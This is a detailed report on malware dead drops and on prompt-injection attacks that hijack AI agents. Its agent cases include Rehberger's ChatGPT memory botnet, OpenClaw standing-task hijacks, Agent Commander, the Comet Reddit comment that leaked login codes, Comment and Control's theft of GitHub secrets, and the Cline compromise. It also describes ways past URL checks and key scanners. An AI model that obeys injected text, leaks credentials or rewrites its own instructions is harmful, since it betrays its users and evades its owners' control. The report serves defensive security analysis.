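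The search also depends on lists of malicious servers compiled by others, because VADER can confirm a drop only when the hidden address is already on one. Eight of the 72 drops existed before their addresses were listed, and a search during that interval would have missed them. The method is therefore good at finding unreported posts that lead to known servers, but less good at finding entirely new operations.

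Georgia Tech's *Hiding in Plain Sight*, a June 2025 news item with the same title as the first study, gives 43 as the number of drops removed. In the study, 43 is the number of active control servers, so the news item's figure may be the server count used by mistake, or it may come from an earlier stage of the removals.

Fuller and colleagues say that removals disrupted at least 6,674 malware samples, three-quarters of those they had identified. But each sample is a file, which may be on many computers or none. Neither study tracked infected machines after the content disappeared, so neither shows how many machines the operators lost control of.

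### Six dead drops in one piece of malware

Removing a dead drop works best when the malware has no backup. In VADER's collection, 1,199 samples had one, but for nearly all of them it was only a second website for reaching the same blockchain records. Of the roughly 6,700 samples outside this blockchain group, only five had a backup.

On 6 May 2026, attackers broke into the official website of JDownloader, a download manager, and replaced some of its download links with links to malware. The developers restored clean downloads on 9 May. Gen Digital, the company behind the Norton and Avast antivirus programs, reports in *Inside the JDownloader Supply-Chain Attack* (2026) that the malicious installers disabled antivirus tools and installed a program that would run any code the operator sent. The malware started with a list of six dead drops instead of a control server address.

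Gen Digital's analysts checked five of the six:

- Two pages, one on Telegraph and one on Rentry, which are both simple publishing sites, held the addresses of two control servers.
- A second page on each of these sites held only a placeholder, apparently in reserve.
- A page on Codeberg, a site for sharing code, did not exist. Someone had removed it, or the operator had never created it.

The analysts did not visit the sixth drop, which was on Tor, a network that conceals where a server is. If every drop failed, the malware would try a list of domain names that changed each week. None of those names was registered at the time. The two control servers were hotel-booking websites that the attackers had taken over, and both were still running on 11 May, when Gen Digital published its findings.

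The removal rate for individual pages means little in a case like this. If moderators had removed three of the four existing public pages, the rate would be 75 per cent, but the operator could still have reached every machine that read the fourth. To cut the operator off, the hosts would have to act together and fairly quickly, and two of the sites are not run by the kind of large company that the Georgia Tech researchers mostly dealt with.

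Gen Digital advised companies to block the four pages. This avoids blocking whole sites, but a company would have to inspect the contents of encrypted traffic to tell one page from another. The safest remedy for people who had run the installer was to reinstall the operating system, which also removed the malware's list of places to look.

### Records that no host can delete

A blockchain is a public record of transactions, with copies kept on many computers. Anyone can add an entry for a fee, and no company or moderator can delete it later. Some malware operators use these entries to store the address of a control server, or even the malware itself. VADER identified 2,200 malware samples, about a quarter of its total, that read from 37 dead drops on blockchains.

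Glupteba, the best-known example, was a botnet of Windows computers whose operators stole passwords, mined cryptocurrency and sold access to the victims' internet connections. The infected machines normally contacted control servers. If those didn't respond, the machines looked in the latest transaction from particular Bitcoin addresses for the encrypted name of a replacement server.

Google moved against the Glupteba botnet in December 2021. Over the previous year, according to Google's *Disrupting the Glupteba operation*, it had closed 1,183 Google accounts and deleted about 63 million Google Docs that helped distribute the malware. It then worked with Cloudflare and other internet companies to take down the control servers, and sued two people it believed were running the botnet from Russia. Google expected these actions to have a significant effect, but warned that the operators would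 probably try to regain control through the Bitcoin backup.

The Hacker News' *Glupteba Botnet* (2022) reports that the botnet returned in June 2022 with a new campaign and a tenfold increase in control servers on Tor since the year before. Researchers at the security company Nozomi Networks made these findings after searching the blockchain for Glupteba's hidden addresses, and SecurityWeek described the campaign as still under way. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, dates the revival to December 2022 and lists affected organisations in 11 countries during 2023. The takedown therefore seems to have disrupted the botnet for between six months and a year. Its return is consistent with Google's warning, but the published accounts don't establish how many old machines came back through the backup and how many were new infections.

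The permanence of a blockchain also helps investigators. Glupteba's operators could not remove their old transactions, so Nozomi could trace their activity afterwards.

In October 2025 Google described a more flexible version called EtherHiding, in which attackers store malicious code in a smart contract, a program kept on a blockchain. Criminals had used the method since 2023. *New Group on the Block* (Magee, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) describes one group that reached its victims through hacked WordPress sites. *DPRK Adopts EtherHiding* (Kojusner, Wallace and Dobson, 2025) reports the first time Google had observed a state-backed group using the method. The North Korean group offered software developers fake job interviews and got them to download infected files as part of a coding test. The malware then fetched more code from a smart contract.

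The contract's owner changed its contents more than 20 times in four months, at an average cost of $1.37 per change. Nobody else could change or remove them. Reading the contract left no record on the blockchain, so researchers had no equivalent of Pastebin's view counts for estimating the number of victims.

However, the malware read the blockchain through ordinary companies that look up blockchain records for their customers, and these companies can block a request or suspend an account. Kojusner and colleagues found that some acted quickly when Google contacted them, while several others did not respond. EtherHiding therefore moved the decision about whether to block the content from the company that hosts it to the companies that provide access to it. Defenders could still ask these companies to act, but one company's cooperation was not enough because the malware could use several of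 them.

Fuller and colleagues also note that when malware reads only the latest transaction, defenders can sometimes add their own transaction to redirect infected machines to a harmless server. They consider this too laborious to use widely, because someone has to work out the details for each kind of malware.

### How operators respond to a takedown

Glupteba is a single case, and its operators might have been unusually persistent. *Marked for Disruption* (Ife, Shen and colleagues, 2021) compared three malware operations that authorities had acted against in late 2015. It used download records from 12 million users of Symantec's products, sampled one day a week for a year. The study measured how the malware spread, not how its operators sent orders, so it is only indirect evidence about dead drops.

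The authorities used a different mix of methods in each of the three cases. Against Dridex, which stole banking passwords, they arrested one operator and set up a sinkhole, redirecting traffic meant for known control servers to their own machines. Against Dorkbot, a worm that stole data and installed other malware, they combined a sinkhole with seizures. They made arrests and seizures against the people behind Dyre, another piece of banking malware. Ife and colleagues tracked Upatre, the malware that Dyre relied on for installation.

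Dridex grew during the sinkhole, using more servers in more countries, and did not start to decline until March 2016. The researchers suggest that its operators may have been retaliating, since they used more American servers and American authorities had helped lead the action. They also suggest that Dridex may have grown because the sinkhole covered its control servers but not the servers distributing the malware.

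Activity fell sharply in the other two cases. Dorkbot's activity had been so erratic beforehand that the fall is hard to attribute to the takedown. Upatre's activity declined for about six weeks. By April 2016, the malware was coming from a file-hosting site and many new domain names instead of the email services it had relied on earlier. Ife and colleagues call such a move "displacement" and an increase in activity, like Dridex's, "defiance". Moving content to new accounts, as some operators in the Marsea study did, is similar to Upatre's move but on a smaller scale.

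Earlier research on botnet spam, cited by Ife and colleagues, found that most takedowns had little effect after six weeks and that those involving seizures tended to last longest. The three operations are consistent with this but too few to confirm it. Deleting a post is weaker than seizing a server because the operator loses only a free page.

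## ChatGPT instances that took orders from GitHub issues

In early October 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger told OpenAI that he could take lasting control of ChatGPT by writing orders in GitHub issues, the public threads where people report bugs or suggest changes to a software project. He presented the attack at Black Hat Europe, a security conference, and described it in January 2025 in *AI Domination*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red.

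### How the demonstration worked

The user asked ChatGPT to look at a GitHub issue that Rehberger had written. ChatGPT fetched the page, and the text on it led the model to save an instruction in its long-term memory to go back to GitHub for further orders. ChatGPT takes the notes in this memory into account in later conversations. Rehberger had planned for one visit a day, but for the demonstration he had ChatGPT check whenever the user started a new conversation.

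Each time ChatGPT returned, it read another issue and followed the instructions in it. The first order changed the user's name in memory. Later ones added more false details, and one made ChatGPT use its image generator to draw the user from its memory. By then the memory described a 102-year-old named Neo who was in the Matrix, and the picture matched. These orders were harmless, but they show that an operator could build on earlier orders and use ChatGPT's tools as well as its text output. In the last part of the demonstration, Rehberger got ChatGPT to send him information about the user.

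This meets both parts of the test for a control channel, because ChatGPT kept the instruction after the first conversation ended and returned to GitHub for new ones. The user had to open a poisoned page only once, and Rehberger could then change the orders by writing on GitHub. In MITRE's terms, this was one-way communication because the orders came through the public site and the results left by another route.

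Greshake and colleagues had shown both elements in 2023, but separately and in a test application. Rehberger combined them in a product that millions of people used, and posted his orders on a real public website.

The attack depended on ChatGPT being able to open web pages, write to its own memory without asking, and start other tools automatically, which are all features that people want in an assistant. Without memory, Rehberger would have lost control at the end of the conversation, and if ChatGPT couldn't browse, changing the stored instruction would have required another injection. OpenAI had a check meant to stop ChatGPT from opening arbitrary sites, but it did not prevent the visits to GitHub.

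An investigator could have learned where the orders came from by reading the note in ChatGPT's memory, much as ESET's researchers learned from the Firefox extension where to find Turla's comment. Investigators often lack such a lead when someone steers an agent. Deleting the issues would have stopped the orders but left the note in place.

Rehberger wrote that the work established the "foundational elements of a novel kind of botnet". That seems fair, and his post is good evidence that such a channel was possible in late 2024. But he doesn't say how often the injection worked, how many instances he controlled at once or how long the stored instruction would have lasted in normal use, so it is hard to judge how dependable the channel would have been.

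### What OpenAI fixed and what Rehberger recommended

The post documents only one fix, which came before the October report. Rehberger had earlier shown an attack he called SpAIware, which also planted an instruction in ChatGPT's memory and used it to leak data from later conversations. In September 2024 OpenAI blocked the leak in its iOS and macOS apps, which until then had lacked the check on web addresses. Web pages could evidently still write to memory after the fix, because the GitHub demonstration relied on that.

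In October, Rehberger recommended three changes to OpenAI:

- ChatGPT should ask the user before it saves a memory.
- OpenAI should revisit the check on web addresses, which he had found ways around.
- ChatGPT should stop using tools automatically once a conversation contains untrusted material.

Asking the user to confirm new memories would have interrupted this attack before it became persistent. In their paper on promptware, Brodt and colleagues rate these confirmations as moderately inconvenient for users and moderately difficult to build, and warn that people will sometimes approve the wrong thing. Restricting the agent's tools limits the damage even when a user approves a bad memory, but it makes an agent less useful if its job is to read pages and act on them.

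*AI Domination* doesn't report which of these recommendations OpenAI adopted. OpenAI has replaced its models several times since the demonstration, so it is not evidence that ChatGPT can still be controlled this way.

### The seven stages of promptware

In a January 2026 paper, Brodt and colleagues adapted the "kill chain", a model security analysts use to divide an intrusion into stages so that defenders can look for places to interrupt it. Their version has seven stages, and they recorded which stages each of 36 published attacks had reached.

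| Stage | What happens | Attacks that reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's text enters the model's input | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The text gets the model to do something its training or its developer's instructions forbid | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The model finds out, on the attacker's behalf, what data and tools are available | 1 |
| Persistence | The instructions survive for later use | 17 |
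| Command and control | The model repeatedly fetches new orders | 2 |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, applications or users | 11 |
| Actions on objective | The attacker gets a result, such as stolen data | 36 |

An attack does not have to include every stage, and none of the 36 included more than five. The ChatGPT demonstration included five, all except reconnaissance and lateral movement. Command and control requires persistence, but an attacker can steal data without either.

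Some of the paper's totals are inconsistent. One sentence implies that 18 attacks achieved persistence, but the table of incidents shows 17 (five in 2024 and twelve in 2025 and January 2026). The paper also gives 15, 21 and 22 as the number of attacks that reached four or more stages, and the table supports 22.

The 17 persistent attacks vary a good deal in strength. Nine leave the instruction in an item such as an email, document or calendar entry, where it has an effect only when the agent retrieves that item again. Six put it in the application's own memory or settings, as Rehberger did, where it can influence every later session. One uses a code repository, and one lasts only for a single session.

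That last case is Reprompt, an attack on Microsoft Copilot and the only other one that Brodt and colleagues say had command and control. After the user clicked a link, Copilot repeatedly fetched new prompts from the attacker's server, so the attacker could keep changing its task. But the paper describes persistence as a foothold that lasts across sessions, and Reprompt's foothold did not. Applied strictly, that definition leaves only one attack with command and control. Reprompt passes the looser test because Copilot kept returning for orders, but the orders came from a dedicated server, not public content.

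The number is low partly because an attacker who gets an agent to run code can install ordinary malware and has less need to control the agent through prompts. Researchers may also have had little reason to build a control channel when a single data theft was enough to prove a product vulnerable.

The researchers selected 36 prominent cases, most of them demonstrations, so the proportions can't show how common each stage is in real attacks. The table does show that published work went much further on persistence than on control. Brodt and colleagues found only three kinds of defence that addressed command and control, because most defensive work had gone into keeping injections out and preventing models from breaking their rules.

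### OpenClaw and its standing instructions

Within weeks of the paper, researchers had built another control channel on OpenClaw, an agent with much more power over its user's computer. The developer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, in late 2025. It runs on the user's own machine and can manage calendars, browse the web and run system commands.

McCauley, Schulz and colleagues (2026), of the AI security company HiddenLayer, described the attack on 3 February in *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw*. In their demonstration, a user asked OpenClaw to summarise a web page, and text on the page made it run a program the researchers had prepared. The program added instructions to a file of standing tasks, which OpenClaw reads every 30 minutes by default. From then on, the agent regularly checked the researchers' server for new tasks and carried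 them out. One task made it hand over its user's stored passwords and access keys.

The program edited a text file, while the model still read the orders and decided how to carry them out. That distinguishes this case from those in which an agent merely installs ordinary malware. This case appeared too late for Brodt and colleagues to count, but it seems to meet their standard.

ChatGPT's memory and OpenClaw's task file are similar because both products automatically load stored text into later sessions. OpenClaw gave that text more authority by putting it in the system prompt, the part of the model's input that normally holds the developer's instructions.

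McCauley and colleagues blamed several design decisions. OpenClaw left nearly all security decisions to the model, which an injection can mislead. It ran tools without asking the user first, and it confined them to an isolated environment only if the user turned that feature on. It marked some outside content as untrusted, but only in certain situations. The agent could also edit the files containing its instructions, which violated an old software security principle that a program should not be able to rewrite its own instructions while it runs.

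They therefore recommended that the user approve tool calls and any change to the agent's skills, tools or system prompt, and that software the agent cannot override enforce the limits. They also advised developers to replace the general ability to run commands with single-purpose tools, and to send all traffic to and from the model through a single point where a filter can inspect it. Routing the traffic this way is difficult because OpenClaw's code called the model from many different places.

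Zenity Labs' *OpenClaw or OpenDoor?* describes a similar result from the same week. Its researchers used an injection to connect OpenClaw to a chat account they controlled, then changed the file that defines the agent's character and used scheduled tasks to reinforce the change. Two teams gained lasting control by different methods, which suggests that the weakness lay more in the general design than in any one feature.

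Neither account gives a success rate, and OpenClaw has changed a lot since. Its developers had issued hundreds of security fixes by March, according to Embrace The Red's *Agent Commander*.

### Agent Commander and partial obedience

Rehberger returned to the subject in March 2026 with *Agent Commander*, named after a server he built to control hijacked agents. Its dashboard listed the agents and let him assign them tasks in plain English. He connected OpenClaw and two related agents, Kimi Claw and NanoClaw, to the server. The injections arrived in an email, a document and a web page. In OpenClaw, he used the same file of standing tasks that HiddenLayer had used. NanoClaw has no such file, so he used a scheduled task there.

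Rehberger could state a goal and leave the agent to work out the steps, whereas an operator of ordinary malware has to specify each command. For example, he asked one agent to open its user's email inbox, take a screenshot and upload it. He expects that attackers will need less and less technical skill as a result.

He also lost some control over what happened. Sometimes an agent followed only part of its planted instructions, and one followed them for a while and then ignored them entirely. Another OpenClaw agent noticed the planted instruction only after it had been compromised, while condensing the day's notes into a memory file.

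An attacker may not know which part of an order an agent carried out. Rehberger points out that this hinders the attacker but offers the victim little reassurance. An agent that misinterprets a malicious order could do damage that nobody intended.

The choice of model made some difference. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 was better at catching the attacks, though after some testing Rehberger found reliable ways past it. NanoClaw was very easy to attack because it didn't specify a model and defaulted to one that was already old. The observations cover only a few agents, and the post doesn't give failure rates. They fit the earlier finding by Ye and colleagues that a model may resist familiar attacks even if it can't reliably tell where a text came from.

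Rehberger advised OpenClaw's users to install updates daily, run the agent on a separate machine and keep most of their personal information away from it. He warned against using a cheaper model for the routine checks of standing tasks, and suggested running the checks less often to save money. He said organisations should keep logs of prompts, watch for changes to the agent's files, and be able to switch an agent off immediately and replace its passwords and keys. He did not release the server software publicly.

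Agent Commander and HiddenLayer's demonstration show that agents can keep an outsider's instructions and return for more. Both used dedicated servers, so they are only indirect evidence about control through public content. Defenders can block a dedicated server more easily than they can block GitHub. Rehberger thinks compromised agents may eventually behave more like spies, making contact rarely and leaving information in dead drops, but he has not demonstrated this with Agent Commander.

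### Demonstrations and real victims

In February 2026 MITRE (2026) added HiddenLayer's attack to ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems, under the title "Command & Control via Prompt Injection". In its investigation of OpenClaw, MITRE recorded whether each technique it found had only been demonstrated or had been "realized" by attackers. It listed indirect prompt injection, poisoning an agent's memory and changing its configuration as demonstrated. The realized techniques included malicious skills, which are add-ons that users install to give an agent new abilities.

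Some real attacks involving skills did achieve persistence. *Bad Memory* (2026), a paper on injections that reach an agent's memory, cites a report by the security company Snyk on a campaign that used ClawHub, a public site for sharing OpenClaw skills. Malicious skills on the site altered the files in which agents keep their memories and their descriptions of themselves, so that the attackers' changes would last. This campaign comes closest to meeting the looser test for a control channel, because strangers published material that changed how agents would behave in later sessions. *Bad Memory* does not say how many agents the campaign affected or describe any agent returning for new orders.

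Carbonato, a botnet that ThreatDown's *CARBONATO* (2026) disclosed in September, is the clearest real case of an AI agent taking repeated orders from criminals. According to The Hacker News' *Carbonato Botnet Compromises Docker Hosts to Deploy Telegram-Controlled Hermes AI Agent* (2026), it breaks into servers where Docker, a common program for running other software, accepts commands from anyone, with no password required. It then installs Hermes Agent, an open-source AI agent, and replaces the file that defines the agent's character. The new 39-line file directs the agent to follow orders sent through the messaging service Telegram, stay on the machine, and collect passwords and keys. A language model turns each order into commands, and the agent sends back the results.

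Carbonato's operators broke in by ordinary means and installed their own agent rather than taking over one already in use. Their control channel was Telegram, not a public page that an agent read in the course of its work. Carbonato is therefore more like a traditional botnet than like Rehberger's demonstration, even though a language model writes the commands.

The agents also worked for the attackers from the start in two campaigns from July 2026 that The Hacker News describes. Palo Alto Networks found that an attacker based in China had used Hermes Agent, with instructions sent over Telegram, to find targets and attack them without human help. The security company Hunt.io reported that attackers used the same agent to break into several systems at Thailand's Ministry of Finance.

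Ordinary malware has also used other people's agents to stay on a machine. Tenable, another security company, describes a worm called Mini Shai-Hulud, and a variant named Miasma, that search a developer's computer for the settings of AI coding tools and change them so that the malware runs whenever those tools start. The model isn't following an outsider's text in these cases, and the worm could do much the same with any program that runs commands when it starts.

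Criminals were trying prompt injection by the summer. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Such an attacker needs only one payment and doesn't have to keep control of the agent afterwards. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for attacking agents this way.

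None of these reports describes an attacker who took over a stranger's working agent by injection and then kept sending it new orders through public content. This may be partly because such an attack would leave little evidence for investigators. Criminals may also have had easier options, as Carbonato's operators did when they found servers without passwords.

Getting enough agents to read the same page is difficult for such an attacker. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) investigates a possible solution that exploits language models' tendency to invent names for online resources that don't exist. If many models invent the same name, an attacker could register it and wait for agents to visit. Kovacs (2026), in *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism*, describes a demonstration in which researchers used this method to get popular AI assistants to run code.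 Once an attacker's code was running, the attacker would no longer need the agent to follow instructions.

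## Comments that steered AI browsers and coding agents, 2025 and 2026

Attackers can steer an AI agent by posting on pages it already reads, without luring it to a new one. Researchers demonstrated this with a Reddit comment against Perplexity's Comet browser, and with GitHub titles and comments against three widely used coding agents. In early 2026, someone apparently used this method to attack Cline, an AI coding tool. People downloaded the resulting unauthorised release about 4,000 times.

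### A Reddit comment and the Comet browser

Comet is a web browser with a built-in AI assistant that can open pages, click and type for its user. In the summer of 2025, Brave, which makes a rival browser, was developing a similar assistant and examined existing products for comparison. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Brave employees Chaikin and Sahib, describes what they found in Comet.

In the demonstration, the user opened a Reddit thread and clicked a button to summarise the page. One comment contained instructions behind a spoiler tag, which covers text until a reader clicks on it. Comet passed part of the page to its model without separating it from the user's request, and the model followed the comment's instructions. Without any further action from the user, Comet then looked up the email address on their Perplexity account page, requested a one-time login code and read the code in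 Gmail, where the user was already logged in. It posted the address and the code as a reply to the Reddit comment, which allowed the attacker to take over the user's Perplexity account.

Browsers have long had rules that stop a page on one site from reading data on another. These rules didn't help here because the assistant itself moved between the sites, using the user's logins.

Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity on 25 July 2025. Perplexity put in a fix two days later, but Brave found the next day that it was incomplete. Another test on 13 August suggested that the flaw was gone, and Brave published its findings on 20 August. After more testing, Brave added a note that Perplexity "still hasn't fully mitigated the kind of attack described here" and that Brave had reported the problem again.

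Brave competes with Perplexity, and its post includes no reply from Perplexity to this note, so an independent test would have been useful. The August test and the later note don't necessarily conflict. Perplexity may have blocked the attack that Brave first reported while differently worded comments still worked, since a company can't test a fix against everything that someone might write.

Chaikin and Sahib recommended that browsers keep the user's instructions separate from page content and check each action the model proposes against what the user asked for. They also recommended that browsers ask the user before any sensitive action and keep agentic browsing separate from ordinary browsing. Separating the two kinds of browsing would probably have helped most here, since an assistant doesn't need access to email to summarise a Reddit thread. In *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*,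 Sahib writes that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in its ChatGPT Atlas browser, and that Brave's later disclosures showed the problem affected more than one product.

### Comment and Control on GitHub

Anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue in a public project or propose a change to its code in a pull request. Some projects now have an AI agent deal with these first. GitHub Actions, the site's automation service, can start the agent as soon as one arrives, often in an environment that also holds secret keys for the project or for paid services.

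The security engineer Aonan Guan found that the text of an issue or pull request could make such an agent publish those keys. He called the attack Comment and Control, a play on command and control, because the instructions arrive and the keys leave through GitHub. *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) describes successful attacks on agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. Guan worked with researchers from Johns Hopkins University on the Google and GitHub attacks.

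Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review checks pull requests for vulnerabilities. Guan put instructions in the title of a pull request, and Claude followed them and posted the results as a "security finding". *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) reports that Guan's first submission, in October 2025, had Claude run only a harmless command. Anthropic asked whether the method could also steal keys, and Guan showed that it could.

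The researchers used an issue's title and several comments to make Google's Gemini CLI Action, which works on issues, publicly post its own key.

GitHub's Copilot Agent, which writes code to resolve issues, was better protected. GitHub's software withheld keys from the commands the agent ran, scanned its work for keys before publication and limited the sites it could contact. Guan got past all three. The limit on sites could not have been a complete defence, because the agent has to reach GitHub to do its job. The attack required a person to assign the issue to Copilot, but the instructions were in text that GitHub doesn't display, so that person would have seen only an innocent request.

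All three companies accepted the findings and paid bounties, though the sums and the remedies were modest:

| Company | Response | Bounty |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Rated the flaw critical, blocked one of the commands the agent could run and expanded the warnings in its documentation | $100 |
| Google | Added protective instructions to the agent's system prompt | $1,337 |
| GitHub | First closed the report as a known issue that it could not reproduce, then reopened it and called the flaw an "architectural limitation" | $500 |

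In SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, Guan said the changes at Anthropic and Google did not fix the underlying problem, because the agents still had more tools than their work required. He thought the attack on Claude would still work in principle with different text, but he had not tried to fully bypass the fix.

By mid-April 2026, when Guan published, none of the companies had issued a public advisory or assigned a CVE, the identifier that security teams use to track a known vulnerability. Lyons and The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* both report this. Guan said he knew of users who were still on a vulnerable version and might never find out that it was vulnerable.

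Anthropic's defence is that the tool was never meant for this use. Its documentation warns that the action is not hardened against prompt injection and advises projects to use it only on pull requests they trust. That limit is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with a severity score of 9.4 out of 10. Projects that set up the tool earlier also might not reread the documentation.

The number of exposed projects is unclear. By default, GitHub withholds keys from workflows when a pull request comes from an outsider's copy of a project, so an attack through a pull request works only on projects that have changed this setting. Guan does not say how many projects have changed it or how often his attacks succeeded.

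### How a stranger's issue reached Cline's releases

Cline is open source. Its developers manage the project on GitHub and distribute it as an extension for code editors and as a command-line program on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (adnanthekhan, 2026) notes that the company had recently celebrated five million installs.

On 21 December 2025 Cline's developers added a workflow that had Claude read and sort each new issue. Any GitHub user could trigger it by opening an issue, and the issue's title went straight into Claude's prompt. Claude could run commands on the machine that handled the job. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) described this setup as equivalent to "giving every GitHub user shell access".

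The developers had restricted the agent so that it could read the project's code but write only to issues. However, the sorting job shared a cache, a store of files that jobs keep to save time, with another job that held the project's publishing credentials and published a test version of Cline every night. Someone who got Claude to run their code could tamper with the cache, and the nightly job would then use the tampered files. Its credentials could also publish ordinary releases, because the registries tied them to the publisher or the package and did not distinguish test versions from finished ones.

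Khan found this in late December and reported it on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. In his tests on a copy of the project, Claude ran the planted code every time, though he doesn't say how many tests he ran. He wrote to a Cline developer on 8 January, to the chief executive on 18 January and to the company's security address again on 7 February. He received only what looked like an automated reply with a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes.

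By then, someone else seems to have had access for more than a week. Krebs on Security (2026) cites the security company grith.ai, which traced the attack to an issue that a stranger opened on 28 January. The issue's title resembled a performance report but included an instruction to install a package. Between 31 January and 3 February, the nightly job failed several times in an unusual way, which Khan recognised as a sign of Cacheract, a tool he had released to demonstrate attacks on caches.

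*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an investigation of the incident, concludes that the intruder found Khan's publicly visible test and used it before Khan announced anything. Khan's test and his tool may therefore both have helped the intruder. But Cline had had Khan's report for almost four weeks when the stranger opened the issue. If the company had switched off the workflow in that time, no agent would have read the issue.

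While replacing its credentials on 9 February, Cline deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. Staff checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but the page didn't list the exposed one. The next day an anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to have credentials for Cline that still worked. Khan told Cline, which replied on 11 February that it had revoked all its old tokens, that an audit had found no unauthorised releases and that users didn't need to do anything.

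At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program. The release differed from the previous version only in an added instruction to install OpenClaw, the open-source agent that HiddenLayer had taken control of in a demonstration two weeks earlier.

The security company StepSecurity flagged the release 14 minutes later. Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, explains that its monitoring system looks for changes in how a project publishes. An automated process had published the earlier versions with a record linking each one to its source code, whereas version 2.3.0 came from a user account and had no such record. StepSecurity could therefore detect the attack without recognising a prompt injection or knowing that an AI agent was involved. The fast alarm was of limited use to people already installing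 the program, because Cline took about eight hours to publish a clean version and withdraw the bad one.

### How many people the Cline release affected

Likhith puts the number of downloads at about 4,000. Krebs on Security writes of thousands of systems, which may be too high, because automated build systems often download the same package repeatedly. But an internal mirror can pass one download on to many machines, so the number of systems could also exceed 4,000. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026) gives independent evidence that the release reached real computers, reporting that Microsoft's threat researchers saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. The editor extensions, which Khan had feared would carry malware to millions of developers, were not affected.

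Opinions differ on how much harm this did. Cline called the impact low because OpenClaw is a legitimate project and the release contained no malicious code. Likhith considered it dangerous to install OpenClaw on someone's computer without asking, because it keeps running in the background and stays when the user removes Cline. He also pointed to a serious vulnerability in older versions of OpenClaw, but that worry seems misplaced, since the release fetched the latest version and the vulnerability had been fixed in January.

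Cline's account is accurate about what was in the package but understates how serious the result was. Several thousand downloads put an agent with wide powers on machines whose owners had not chosen it and might not know to update or restrict it. But none of the published accounts describes the intruder sending orders to these copies of OpenClaw. The Cline release also did not replace the agent's instructions to make it obey the intruder, as the operators of the Carbonato botnet did with their agent. The intruder may have been making a point, or may have planned a later stage that was prevented when the package was withdrawn.

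Updating Cline did not remove OpenClaw, so the company told affected users to update and then uninstall OpenClaw separately. It revoked the right token this time and checked every release since 21 December in all four places it distributes its software, comparing each npm package with the source code file by file. It found nothing else unauthorised. A public advisory, GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), appeared on 19 February, though its summary covers only the altered package and not the injection.

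Cline also stopped using AI to sort issues and said that any future automation would have read-only access and be unable to run commands. The jobs that publish releases no longer use the cache. The company eliminated long-lived npm tokens, so only its automated process can publish, and staff now check that revoked credentials no longer work. Cline told Khan that its slow response to his report had been "unacceptable" and began setting up a formal process for handling such reports.

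Cline explains how a stranger's issue could have led to the theft of its credentials, but doesn't state that the intruder got them this way. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that the exact method has not been publicly confirmed, and Khan called the sorting workflow only "the most obvious path". That route is still by far the most likely explanation, because the nightly job began failing three days after the stranger's issue, and the intruder used one of the tokens that job held.

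### Open to strangers, with the owner's powers

In all of these cases, anyone with a free account could write the text, and the agent read it during a broader task. Comet's user wanted a summary of the thread, and Cline's developers wanted Claude to sort whatever arrived. The agents also had access to things the writers did not, such as a logged-in email account or a project's secret keys.

The programmer Simon Willison, whom Krebs on Security quotes, has a similar rule for judging when an agent is liable to leak data. He warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside, which he calls the "lethal trifecta". Comet and the three GitHub agents had all three. An owner can apply the rule without guessing how well a model resists injections, and removing any one of the three should prevent the theft.

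An owner may struggle to work out what an agent can do, though. Cline's developers could have read their agent's permissions and concluded that the worst it could do was post a silly reply to an issue. But there was a route to the publishing credentials through a cache that wasn't in the list of permissions. Removing the agent's ability to run commands would have closed that route even if nobody had noticed it.

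The attacks differed in how closely they resembled a control channel. The attack on Comet was a single injection, even though Reddit carried both the instructions and the stolen data. The assistant saved nothing and had no reason to return to the thread, so editing the comment would have affected only the next person to summarise the page. The Cline attack, as far as anyone knows, also needed only one successful injection. After that, the intruder ran ordinary code and used stolen credentials.

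Comment and Control came closer, at least where a workflow starts automatically. Guan stresses that posting an issue or a pull request is enough to start the agent, so the attacker doesn't have to wait for a victim to open a page. The attacker can then send another order by posting again, and read the answer on the same site. But the attacker has no lasting hold on the agent. Unlike the ChatGPT instances that Johann Rehberger had sent back to GitHub for orders, these agents started afresh each time, so every new order had to succeed as a separate injection. The route also depended on the owner's workflow, and the owner could close it by changing one setting.

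### Attacks and hidden markers on GitHub

People rarely attempt such attacks outside demonstrations. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched about 143 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments, most of them from June to September 2026, for text that the site doesn't display but an agent would receive. They filtered the results with language models, checked the rest by hand, and found 43 attacks on other people's agents.

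More than half of the 43 were aimed at agents that a project's maintainers used to sort issues, review code or run automated jobs. One in five named the agent's actual tools or output fields, so the attackers had evidently studied the project's setup. One appeared in July 2026 in the public project for Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. Maintainers saw a routine bug report, but it contained hidden instructions for the agent that looks for duplicate issues to expose an access token.

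Nakibly and Babo replayed the attacks offline against five models used in place of the targeted agents. One small, fast model carried out 19 per cent of the attacks. None succeeded when the researchers removed the hidden comments before the model read the text. Projects can easily take this precaution, and choosing a stronger model would apparently also help.

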